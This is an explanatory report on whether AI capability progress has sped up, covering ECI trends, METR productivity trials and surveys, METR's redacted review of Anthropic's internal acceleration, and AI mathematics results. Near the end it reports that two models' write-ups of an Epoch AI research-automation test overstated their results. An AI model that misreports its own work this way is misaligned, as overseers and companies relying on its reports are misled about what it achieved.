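- a line that may change slope once
- a line with an extra term that makes it steepen very slowly
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a fixed date

The testing procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation. For ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores. It then added the next data point, fitted the curves again and repeated this until the end of the series. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error.

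As described earlier, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on every measure except WeirdML, and this result held under four ways of preparing the data. But several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. This matters most for long-range forecasts, because curves that nearly coincide up to 2026 can be far apart by 2028.

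WeirdML is weaker evidence against acceleration than it may seem. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in slope.

Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, but the actual record was 162.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed 144 in March 2025, so anyone who relied on the old trend would have been more than a year behind.

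The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Its more recent tests give some reason to take the warning seriously. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of ECI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes another test, in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. Both results are about the level of capability, though, and measuring the pace would take repeated tests.

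### Was Mythos Preview a jump above the trend?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd estimated that those two months brought about six months' worth of progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Epoch AI had no official score for the model, but outsiders who converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale got about 161, roughly on trend. Todd had heard that this was still slightly too high, because Anthropic had set the 130 mark using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did.

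Epoch AI's September scores suggest that both descriptions are fair. Opus 4.6 scored 155 in February, two points below the trend. Mythos Preview scored 161 in early April, a gain that would take about five months at 14 points a year, so it was a big jump for Anthropic. But the trend had reached about 159.5 by then, so Mythos Preview was only around six weeks ahead of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later that month.

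Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger.
- AI was learning general skills for working independently, which would make further progress faster and faster.
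- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Todd thought the first two were the most plausible, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Fable 5 is an especially useful case because it shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). In June, Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line. The test is lenient because Epoch AI included Fable 5's own score when fitting the line, but a lasting break in the trend should still have produced a larger gap.

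No model beat Fable 5 before September. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July and scored about two points below the trend line. Someone looking at the index in April could have concluded that an explosion in capabilities was starting, and in August that progress had levelled off, but by November the index was above the trend again. A few months of scores are not enough to show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

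The public index does not settle whether Mythos was a jump in agentic coding, the ability to carry out long programming jobs independently. Todd's best guess is that AECI includes more agentic coding and that progress at the top of ECI depends more on mathematics.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Saying that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI believes this is true of ECI, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither ECI nor any other measure of AI capability has this property.

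A scale with equal steps is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, because heating a given object from 10 to 20 degrees takes the same amount of heat as heating it from 20 to 30. Exam marks usually don't form an interval scale. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better.

Lewis's example from AI is the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised METR's 50% time horizon from 293 minutes to 719. If every minute counts equally, it was a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. If every doubling counts equally, it was 1.3 doublings, or several months' progress. On ECI, it was 5 points. All three scales put Opus 4.6 ahead, but they give very different impressions of how far.

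Lewis argues that the time horizon may not be the more natural unit, even though an hour is a fixed length, because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. An adult can answer a times-table question in a second and might need weeks for a doctoral exam question, yet few would say that a doctoral student is a million times better at mathematics than someone who knows only their times tables. Exponential growth in the time horizon could therefore reflect steady growth in ability. On METR's tasks, Lewis finds that each extra six percentage points in the share of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

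In ECI, the logistic curve sets the size of the steps, so going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as going from 95% to 98%. Lewis accepts that the exact curve makes little difference to the overall picture. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was just as good.

The more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Companies and researchers make new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and Epoch AI reports adding seven to ECI around the start of July 2026 alone. Many of those added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models are good at. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Part of the acceleration might therefore come from a change in what the index measures.

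METR's results may not be independent confirmation, because they could have the same flaw. The share of tasks solved starts rising faster at around 25%, roughly where models finish the very short software steps and move on to the longer HCAST tasks. Lewis expects HCAST to separate models more sharply, because a long task requires many steps to go right, which magnifies small differences in reliability. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark without this kind of switch between sets of tasks.

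Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could separate models more sharply by ability, in which case the formula already allows for it and the acceleration is real. A distortion in the short tasks also cannot explain why METR's horizon grew fastest after o1, on the longer tasks where Fithian found progress was harder. The artefact is probably worth taking seriously as an explanation for some of the 2024 acceleration, but there is little reason yet to think it explains all of it.

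### What survives a change of scale

Lewis's objection weakens claims about acceleration more than claims about how models rank. If every ECI point above the April 2024 record counted as only 8.3/15.5 (a little over half) of a point below it, the two slopes would be equal and the acceleration would disappear, but every model would keep its rank. Rejecting this new scale requires a reason from outside the index.

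If the scores are rescaled in a way that keeps the models in order, their rankings don't change, and neither does how long it took to reach a given level. For example, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the Chinese company Z.ai first matched it in April 2026 with GLM-5.1. The gap is eight months on any such scale.

How long each model stays in first place is another measure that needs only ranks and dates. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by o1, was a little over three months. This fits with faster progress after 2024, but more competition or more frequent releases could also shorten the leads. Lewis imagines a company with a far better model that it can release all at once or as 100 small upgrades. Releasing the upgrades would produce 100 new leaders without any more progress.

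Forecasts of ECI scores can be tested without knowing what a point of ECI means. Epoch AI's interval for November could be checked against the actual score, and the scores also show that the old trend failed after 2024. A straight line on ECI is therefore a useful baseline for predicting the next score, but it can't show that AI is becoming "twice as capable" at regular intervals. "Twice as fast" also has a meaning only on a named scale, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled in a year needs the same qualification.

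Large differences also depend less than small ones on the choice of scale and benchmarks. Lewis agrees that people can roughly rank the size of gaps, and that some scales are too absurd to take seriously. Only a very odd scale would make the progress from GPT-4 to Fable 5 look trivial, but a change from 14 to 16 points a year could easily come from adding a few new benchmarks.

### The falling cost of a given score

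One way to avoid the problem of unequal steps between scores is to pick a score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or halves roughly every four to five months.

Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely with the choice of benchmark and score. *The Price of Progress* cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that prices fall by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Another estimate was a factor of 24.5 a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but only about 3 a year on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

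Falling costs show how quickly existing abilities become affordable, but not how quickly new ones appear. If the best models stopped improving, engineers could keep making them cheaper for years. Lewis adds that matching an older model with a tenth of the computing power does not make a new model ten times as capable.

The best models could also be improving only because companies spend more on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this by recalculating the growth in time horizons under different cost limits. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the tightest limit. The main weakness of this check is that models may succeed more often on tasks that happen to be cheap for their length, which would make long tasks look cheaper than they usually are.

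## Controlled trials: how much AI helps and how much people think it helps

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do on its own. People who use AI at work provide another kind of evidence when they report how much faster it makes them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that tested both how much AI tools helped and how accurate these reports were.

### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

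Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and logged their hours.

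Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. AI can raise both counts even when no more work gets done, because it tends to write longer code and people can split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define every task before the coin flip.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks in the AI group were, by chance, slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for that.

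Almost everyone had expected the opposite. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result were:

| | Time with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction of 34 economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Prediction of 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The outside experts had a detailed description of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer, but they were further off than the developers. The developers barely changed their minds after many hours using the tools.

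The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference AI made. This is hard to learn from experience, because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make it feel faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap between what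 developers believed and what was measured.

### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, as well as about how much. One weakness, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) points out, is that the developers knew when they were using AI, because a coding assistant has no placebo. Another is that the developers reported their own working times. But logging the hours a task took is easier than estimating the hours AI saved, and the researchers found a similar slowdown with other measures of time.

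Only sixteen people took part, and their results varied a lot. Four were faster with AI, including Quentin Anthony, who cut his task times by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Anthony thought others lost time because the models always seemed close to a solution.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The AI's output was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The fifth explanation was that developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

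Several of these conditions don't apply to someone starting a small new project or working in unfamiliar code, and the researchers warned against applying the result to such work. They also expected that better models could speed up even these developers. The 19% slowdown was measured with earlier models, and people who cite it as evidence about the models of late 2026 are misusing it.

A trial at a single date measures AI's effect on people's work at that time, so it can't measure pace either. That effect may differ greatly from the AI's level of capability. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests. That was impressive for an early 2025 model, but it left the developer with work to do.

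People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Freelancers who used Copilot finished a small, self-contained programming task 56% faster, but estimated their gain at about 35%. So subtracting the same amount from every self-report wouldn't correct the errors.

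Across the wider literature, people's estimates of how much AI helps tend to be high. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds that the highest figures come from users and vendors and the lowest from independent measurements, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. Some of that gap is because the studies measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a later review, also finds that neutral and negative results are more common in objective measurements than in people's impressions.

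### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it reported these changes in the time tasks took with AI:

| | Estimate | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
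| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but the interval around each includes zero effect. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that nevertheless announced an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten people, and METR considered the data unreliable.

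The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

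A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. With AI, all ten tasks take 14.5 hours instead of 20, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer leaves the three tasks with the 80% saving out of the trial, the measured saving will be just 5%.

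METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026. This argument depends on developers being able to tell roughly which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have refused because of the money.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers. The overall speed-up is 6% in the unadjusted data and 20% after adjusting for them, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. This suggests that the missing data could hide a considerable speed-up, but probably not a huge one for the average participant, at least with the tools of late 2025. The most enthusiastic users, who were the least likely to take part, may have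 gained much more.

In the second trial, it was also unclear how many hours to count, because developers who set an agent to work often do something else while it runs. This problem will get worse as AI improves, and METR has looked for other methods. In one attempt, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. AI seemed to reduce the human time needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper bound and considers the true productivity gain substantially lower.

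In a newer trial design, nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models only four months apart. The result is direct evidence that newer models help people more, and it comes closer to measuring pace than either earlier trial. But it covers one task with an easily measured goal, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

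### Time saved and value gained

Even an accurate measurement of time saved can exaggerate how useful AI is, because people change what they work on. In May, METR (2026) gave the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. Without AI, each document and each pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

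The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 1.33 times as fast at it. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, so the engineer is 1.5 times as fast at that. The gain in value usually lies somewhere between these figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

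The three figures move apart when AI has a larger effect on one kind of work. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up on the old work | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| Gain in value | 1.41 times | 2.24 times |
| Speed-up on the new work | 1.5 times | 3 times |

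Someone who says "this would have taken me three times as long without AI" may therefore be right about the time and still have produced much less than three times the value. "Cadillac tasks" is METR's name for low-value jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick. The order of the three figures also depends on people knowing where AI helps them, and they may not.

More output from individuals doesn't always mean more finished work. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers with AI produced 30% more code but had no statistically significant increase in completed software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average time to review a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5, as colleagues had more code to check.

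### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The largest groups were 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own contacts, so they were not a random sample. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

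One question asked how much longer the tasks would take without AI, and the median answer was three times. METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

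The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People also estimated the gain in value at three dates, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR collected all of these figures at once, asking people to recall the first and forecast the last. The rise therefore shows only that people believe AI is helping them more, and that belief may partly reflect what they have read about AI progress. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their reports in 2027 match their predictions.

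The survey's estimate of 1.3 for March 2025 is the easiest to compare with a measurement. METR notes that it roughly matches what the developers in the first trial believed, and they were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so this doesn't prove that its respondents were wrong. But the developers in the trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 minutes divided by 80). Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the survey's estimate of 2 for March 2026 to about 1.3, while correcting for an error like the one in the Copilot trial would raise it.

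METR checked whether each respondent's answers were consistent and removed 10 people whose answers had too many problems. Most of the rest were reasonably consistent, but that is only limited evidence that their answers were accurate. The developers in the 2025 trial were also consistent, estimating a 24% speedup from AI beforehand and 20% afterwards, and were wrong both times.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible reasons. The employees may know about the earlier trial and have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or they may have corrected too far. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to work where it helps more. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation, but the survey results aren't enough to tell which is right.

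### What first-hand experience is worth

The largest claims seem to be the least reliable. METR examined seven people who gave answers of at least ten times to two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that they had increased the quantity of work more than its value. It had too little information to judge the last two. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees put their speed-up at as much as 12 times.

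Experts can also misjudge how much AI helps. The developers in the 2025 trial did so despite knowing their projects better than almost anyone, and machine-learning experts made worse predictions than they did. An ordinary user who finds a chatbot much more helpful than last year, or no better, usually has even less to compare it with. People may say that AI saves them time whether or not it does, so their reports should change an outsider's estimate of the effect only a little.

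First-hand experience is more useful when it includes something others can check. If a programmer says an agent wrote a working program overnight and publishes the code, other people can run it and see what the model can do. But nobody can check a programmer's claim that AI makes them five times as productive unless they know how much the programmer would have done without AI.

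## Observation: a look inside one AI company and results in research

Outsiders normally can't check how much faster an AI company's research has become, but between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR researchers study internal data and interview staff. The claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed comes from METR's report of 5 November.

### What METR had to work with

The main public evidence is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The series includes models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by code name. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

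METR also saw figures on training compute, headcount, the efficiency of training methods, code output and spending on AI agents, according to long extracts in the newsletter thezvi. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered many topics but not the most sensitive ones.

METR depended heavily on Anthropic's help. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration of AI research. It described its information pipeline as relatively narrow. Anthropic also refused a small number of its requests for data.

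### How much faster?

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the 95% interval, which presumably reflects only the scatter in the scores, because it also allows for doubts about what the scores mean. After a year at 1.3 times the old pace, Anthropic would be less than four months ahead of its old trend, compared with two years ahead at 3 times.

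The result also depends on the period used for comparison. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than METR's baseline, its recent pace is about 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9. Some of the gain may come from catching up with competitors, as Todd suggested for Mythos.

The public ECI offers a rough check, because a company that is only catching up can't raise the record score. The record rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026, compared with a trend of 14 points a year. That speed-up of about 1.4 times is within METR's wider range but just below the 95% interval for AECI. The estimate is also shaky because individual scores are uncertain.

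### Models the public has not seen

Unreleased models explain part of the difference between estimates. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model. According to Infobae, METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, though thezvi accepts that one could argue this from the public models alone.

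If every model came out exactly four months after Anthropic finished it, the public would see the same rate of progress, four months late. But a change of pace takes longer to show up fully. Suppose a company's score rises by 14 points a year until October 2025 and by 26.6 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. By October 2026, insiders have seen a gain of 26.6 points over the year. With the same four-month delay, outsiders have seen four months at the old pace and eight at the new one, a gain of 22.4 points, so they estimate a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

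A four-month delay is realistic, since Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and had not released it when METR's report came out. The delay may also change, and in a year when companies hold models back longer than usual, progress looks slower from outside than it is.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

The public part of METR's argument works largely by elimination. Companies have been adding training compute for years, and METR expects each further gain to take more effort, so a steady increase in compute can explain steady progress. For progress to speed up, either compute has to grow faster or some other input has to increase a great deal.

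METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Todd had favoured an unusually large increase in training compute as one explanation for the Mythos jump, and METR's conclusion counts against it, at least as an account of the whole year. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers had begun to use AI extensively in their own work, so that is the obvious candidate for the cause.

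AI isn't the only possible cause of the acceleration. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, had a few very good ideas or spent more on experiments. METR lists such factors among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Infobae reports METR's rough estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is very uncertain about the 80%, and outsiders have almost no way to check it.

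People still direct most of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

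### Twelve times as productive, but only twice as fast

Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them far more than METR's estimate would suggest. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated in October that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, staff had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

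METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. The second problem would remain even if every answer were accurate. Suppose a project needs 12 weeks of staff work and 12 weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times as productive, the project takes 13 weeks instead of 24, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. If AI makes them only 6 times as productive, it takes 14 weeks, so doubling their productivity from there saves one week.

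So a 12-fold gain for individuals could be real even though the company's pace has only doubled. But if the project needed 4 weeks of staff work and 20 weeks of waiting, the same gain would make it less than 1.2 times as fast.

METR had been sceptical of such figures before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

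Anthropic had also reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the models were that useful.

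Counting code avoids self-reports but requires other assumptions. Kwa (2026) started from the eightfold rise in code per day that Anthropic reported and assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa used standard economic models to estimate the effect on total output. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, a doubling of researchers' output would shorten the 24-week project only to 18 weeks.

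Anthropic's official estimate was much lower than its employees' answers. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its task-based tests were saturating. METR also reviewed the report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

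A risk report gives a company a reason to understate its progress, because faster progress can trigger stricter obligations under its own safety policy. This could explain an understatement even from a company about to sell shares, which might be expected to exaggerate. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic already seems to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Evidence that readers have to take on trust

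METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material. As a result, METR writes, "the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal".

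Much of the report therefore depends on how far readers trust METR's account of documents they have not seen. There is little reason to doubt METR's honesty, since it takes no payment from Anthropic and has publicly criticised the company's risk reports. The finding also went against the METR team's expectations. According to thezvi, they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

METR's interpretation could still be wrong. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. The METR team disagreed among themselves. They also had only the material Anthropic gave them, which could mislead even a careful, honest reviewer if it was incomplete.

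thezvi thinks METR is hinting that the AECI scores are only the part of the case it was allowed to make, and that the hidden part is stronger. That may be true, but METR describes so much of the hidden material as ambiguous that readers shouldn't treat it as additional support for the doubling. The AECI estimate and its interval are the strongest part of the public case.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it doesn't help an outsider judge the estimate,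 because Anthropic could make it whether the hidden evidence was strong or weak.

McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but finds it hard to say by exactly how much. His agreement adds only a little support to METR's estimate, since both rely on the same internal data.

Later reports may be easier to check. In October, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments from that work without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

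### Solved problems in mathematics

A mathematical proof requires much less trust in the company whose model produced it, because mathematicians can check the proof themselves or with a computer. A model also can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong contributor djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. In the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 were solved. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a full year was four. Only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim), compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

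AI has solved 32 problems in six months, 16 times the old record rate. That rate can jump even when AI improves steadily, so it doesn't show that AI is improving 16 times as fast. Suppose 40 problems all have a difficulty between 9 and 10 on some scale, and models improve by one unit a year. The models will solve none of the problems for years and then all 40 in a single year. The count also depends on how many problems companies try and how much computing power they use on them.

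The rate can't last long either. At most 68 of the 100 problems are left, enough for roughly a year at the current rate, and they are probably harder than the ones already solved. The count is therefore much better evidence about how good AI is at mathematics than about how fast it is improving. Still, it is very hard to reconcile with the claim that the models have stalled.

### A training method that models failed to find

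Epoch AI tested an ability that matters more directly for Anthropic's research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

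The write-ups by GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 overstated their results. A company that relied on these write-ups would have overestimated what the agents had found, as it might if it relied on polls of its staff.

Epoch AI's result is compatible with Anthropic's pace having doubled. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the important ideas, which is roughly how Anthropic's staff described their work to METR. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

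The test is a limited measure of how much work AI researchers could soon lose to automation. It covers only one method. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human method had already worked, while many researchers presumably spend months on ideas that fail. The two models came out in June and July, before Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

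AI's success in solving famous mathematics problems and its failure to invent a training method seem to fit a broader pattern. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

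Reinforcement learning would tend to produce such a gap because it relies on checkable answers. But Epoch AI's test doesn't fit the division neatly, since a training method can also be scored. The cost of checking may matter as much as whether checking is possible. A computer can verify a formal proof cheaply, but each new training idea needs an experiment, so a model gets far fewer attempts for the same money. If that is the main obstacle, cheaper experiments and better judgment about which ones to run would both help.

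The gap can also grow while performance on both kinds of task improves quickly. If success on verifiable tasks rises from 40% to 90% while success on open-ended tasks rises from 20% to 40%, the gap widens from 20 points to 50, even though success on open-ended tasks has doubled. In OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, performance also improved quickly from a low level.

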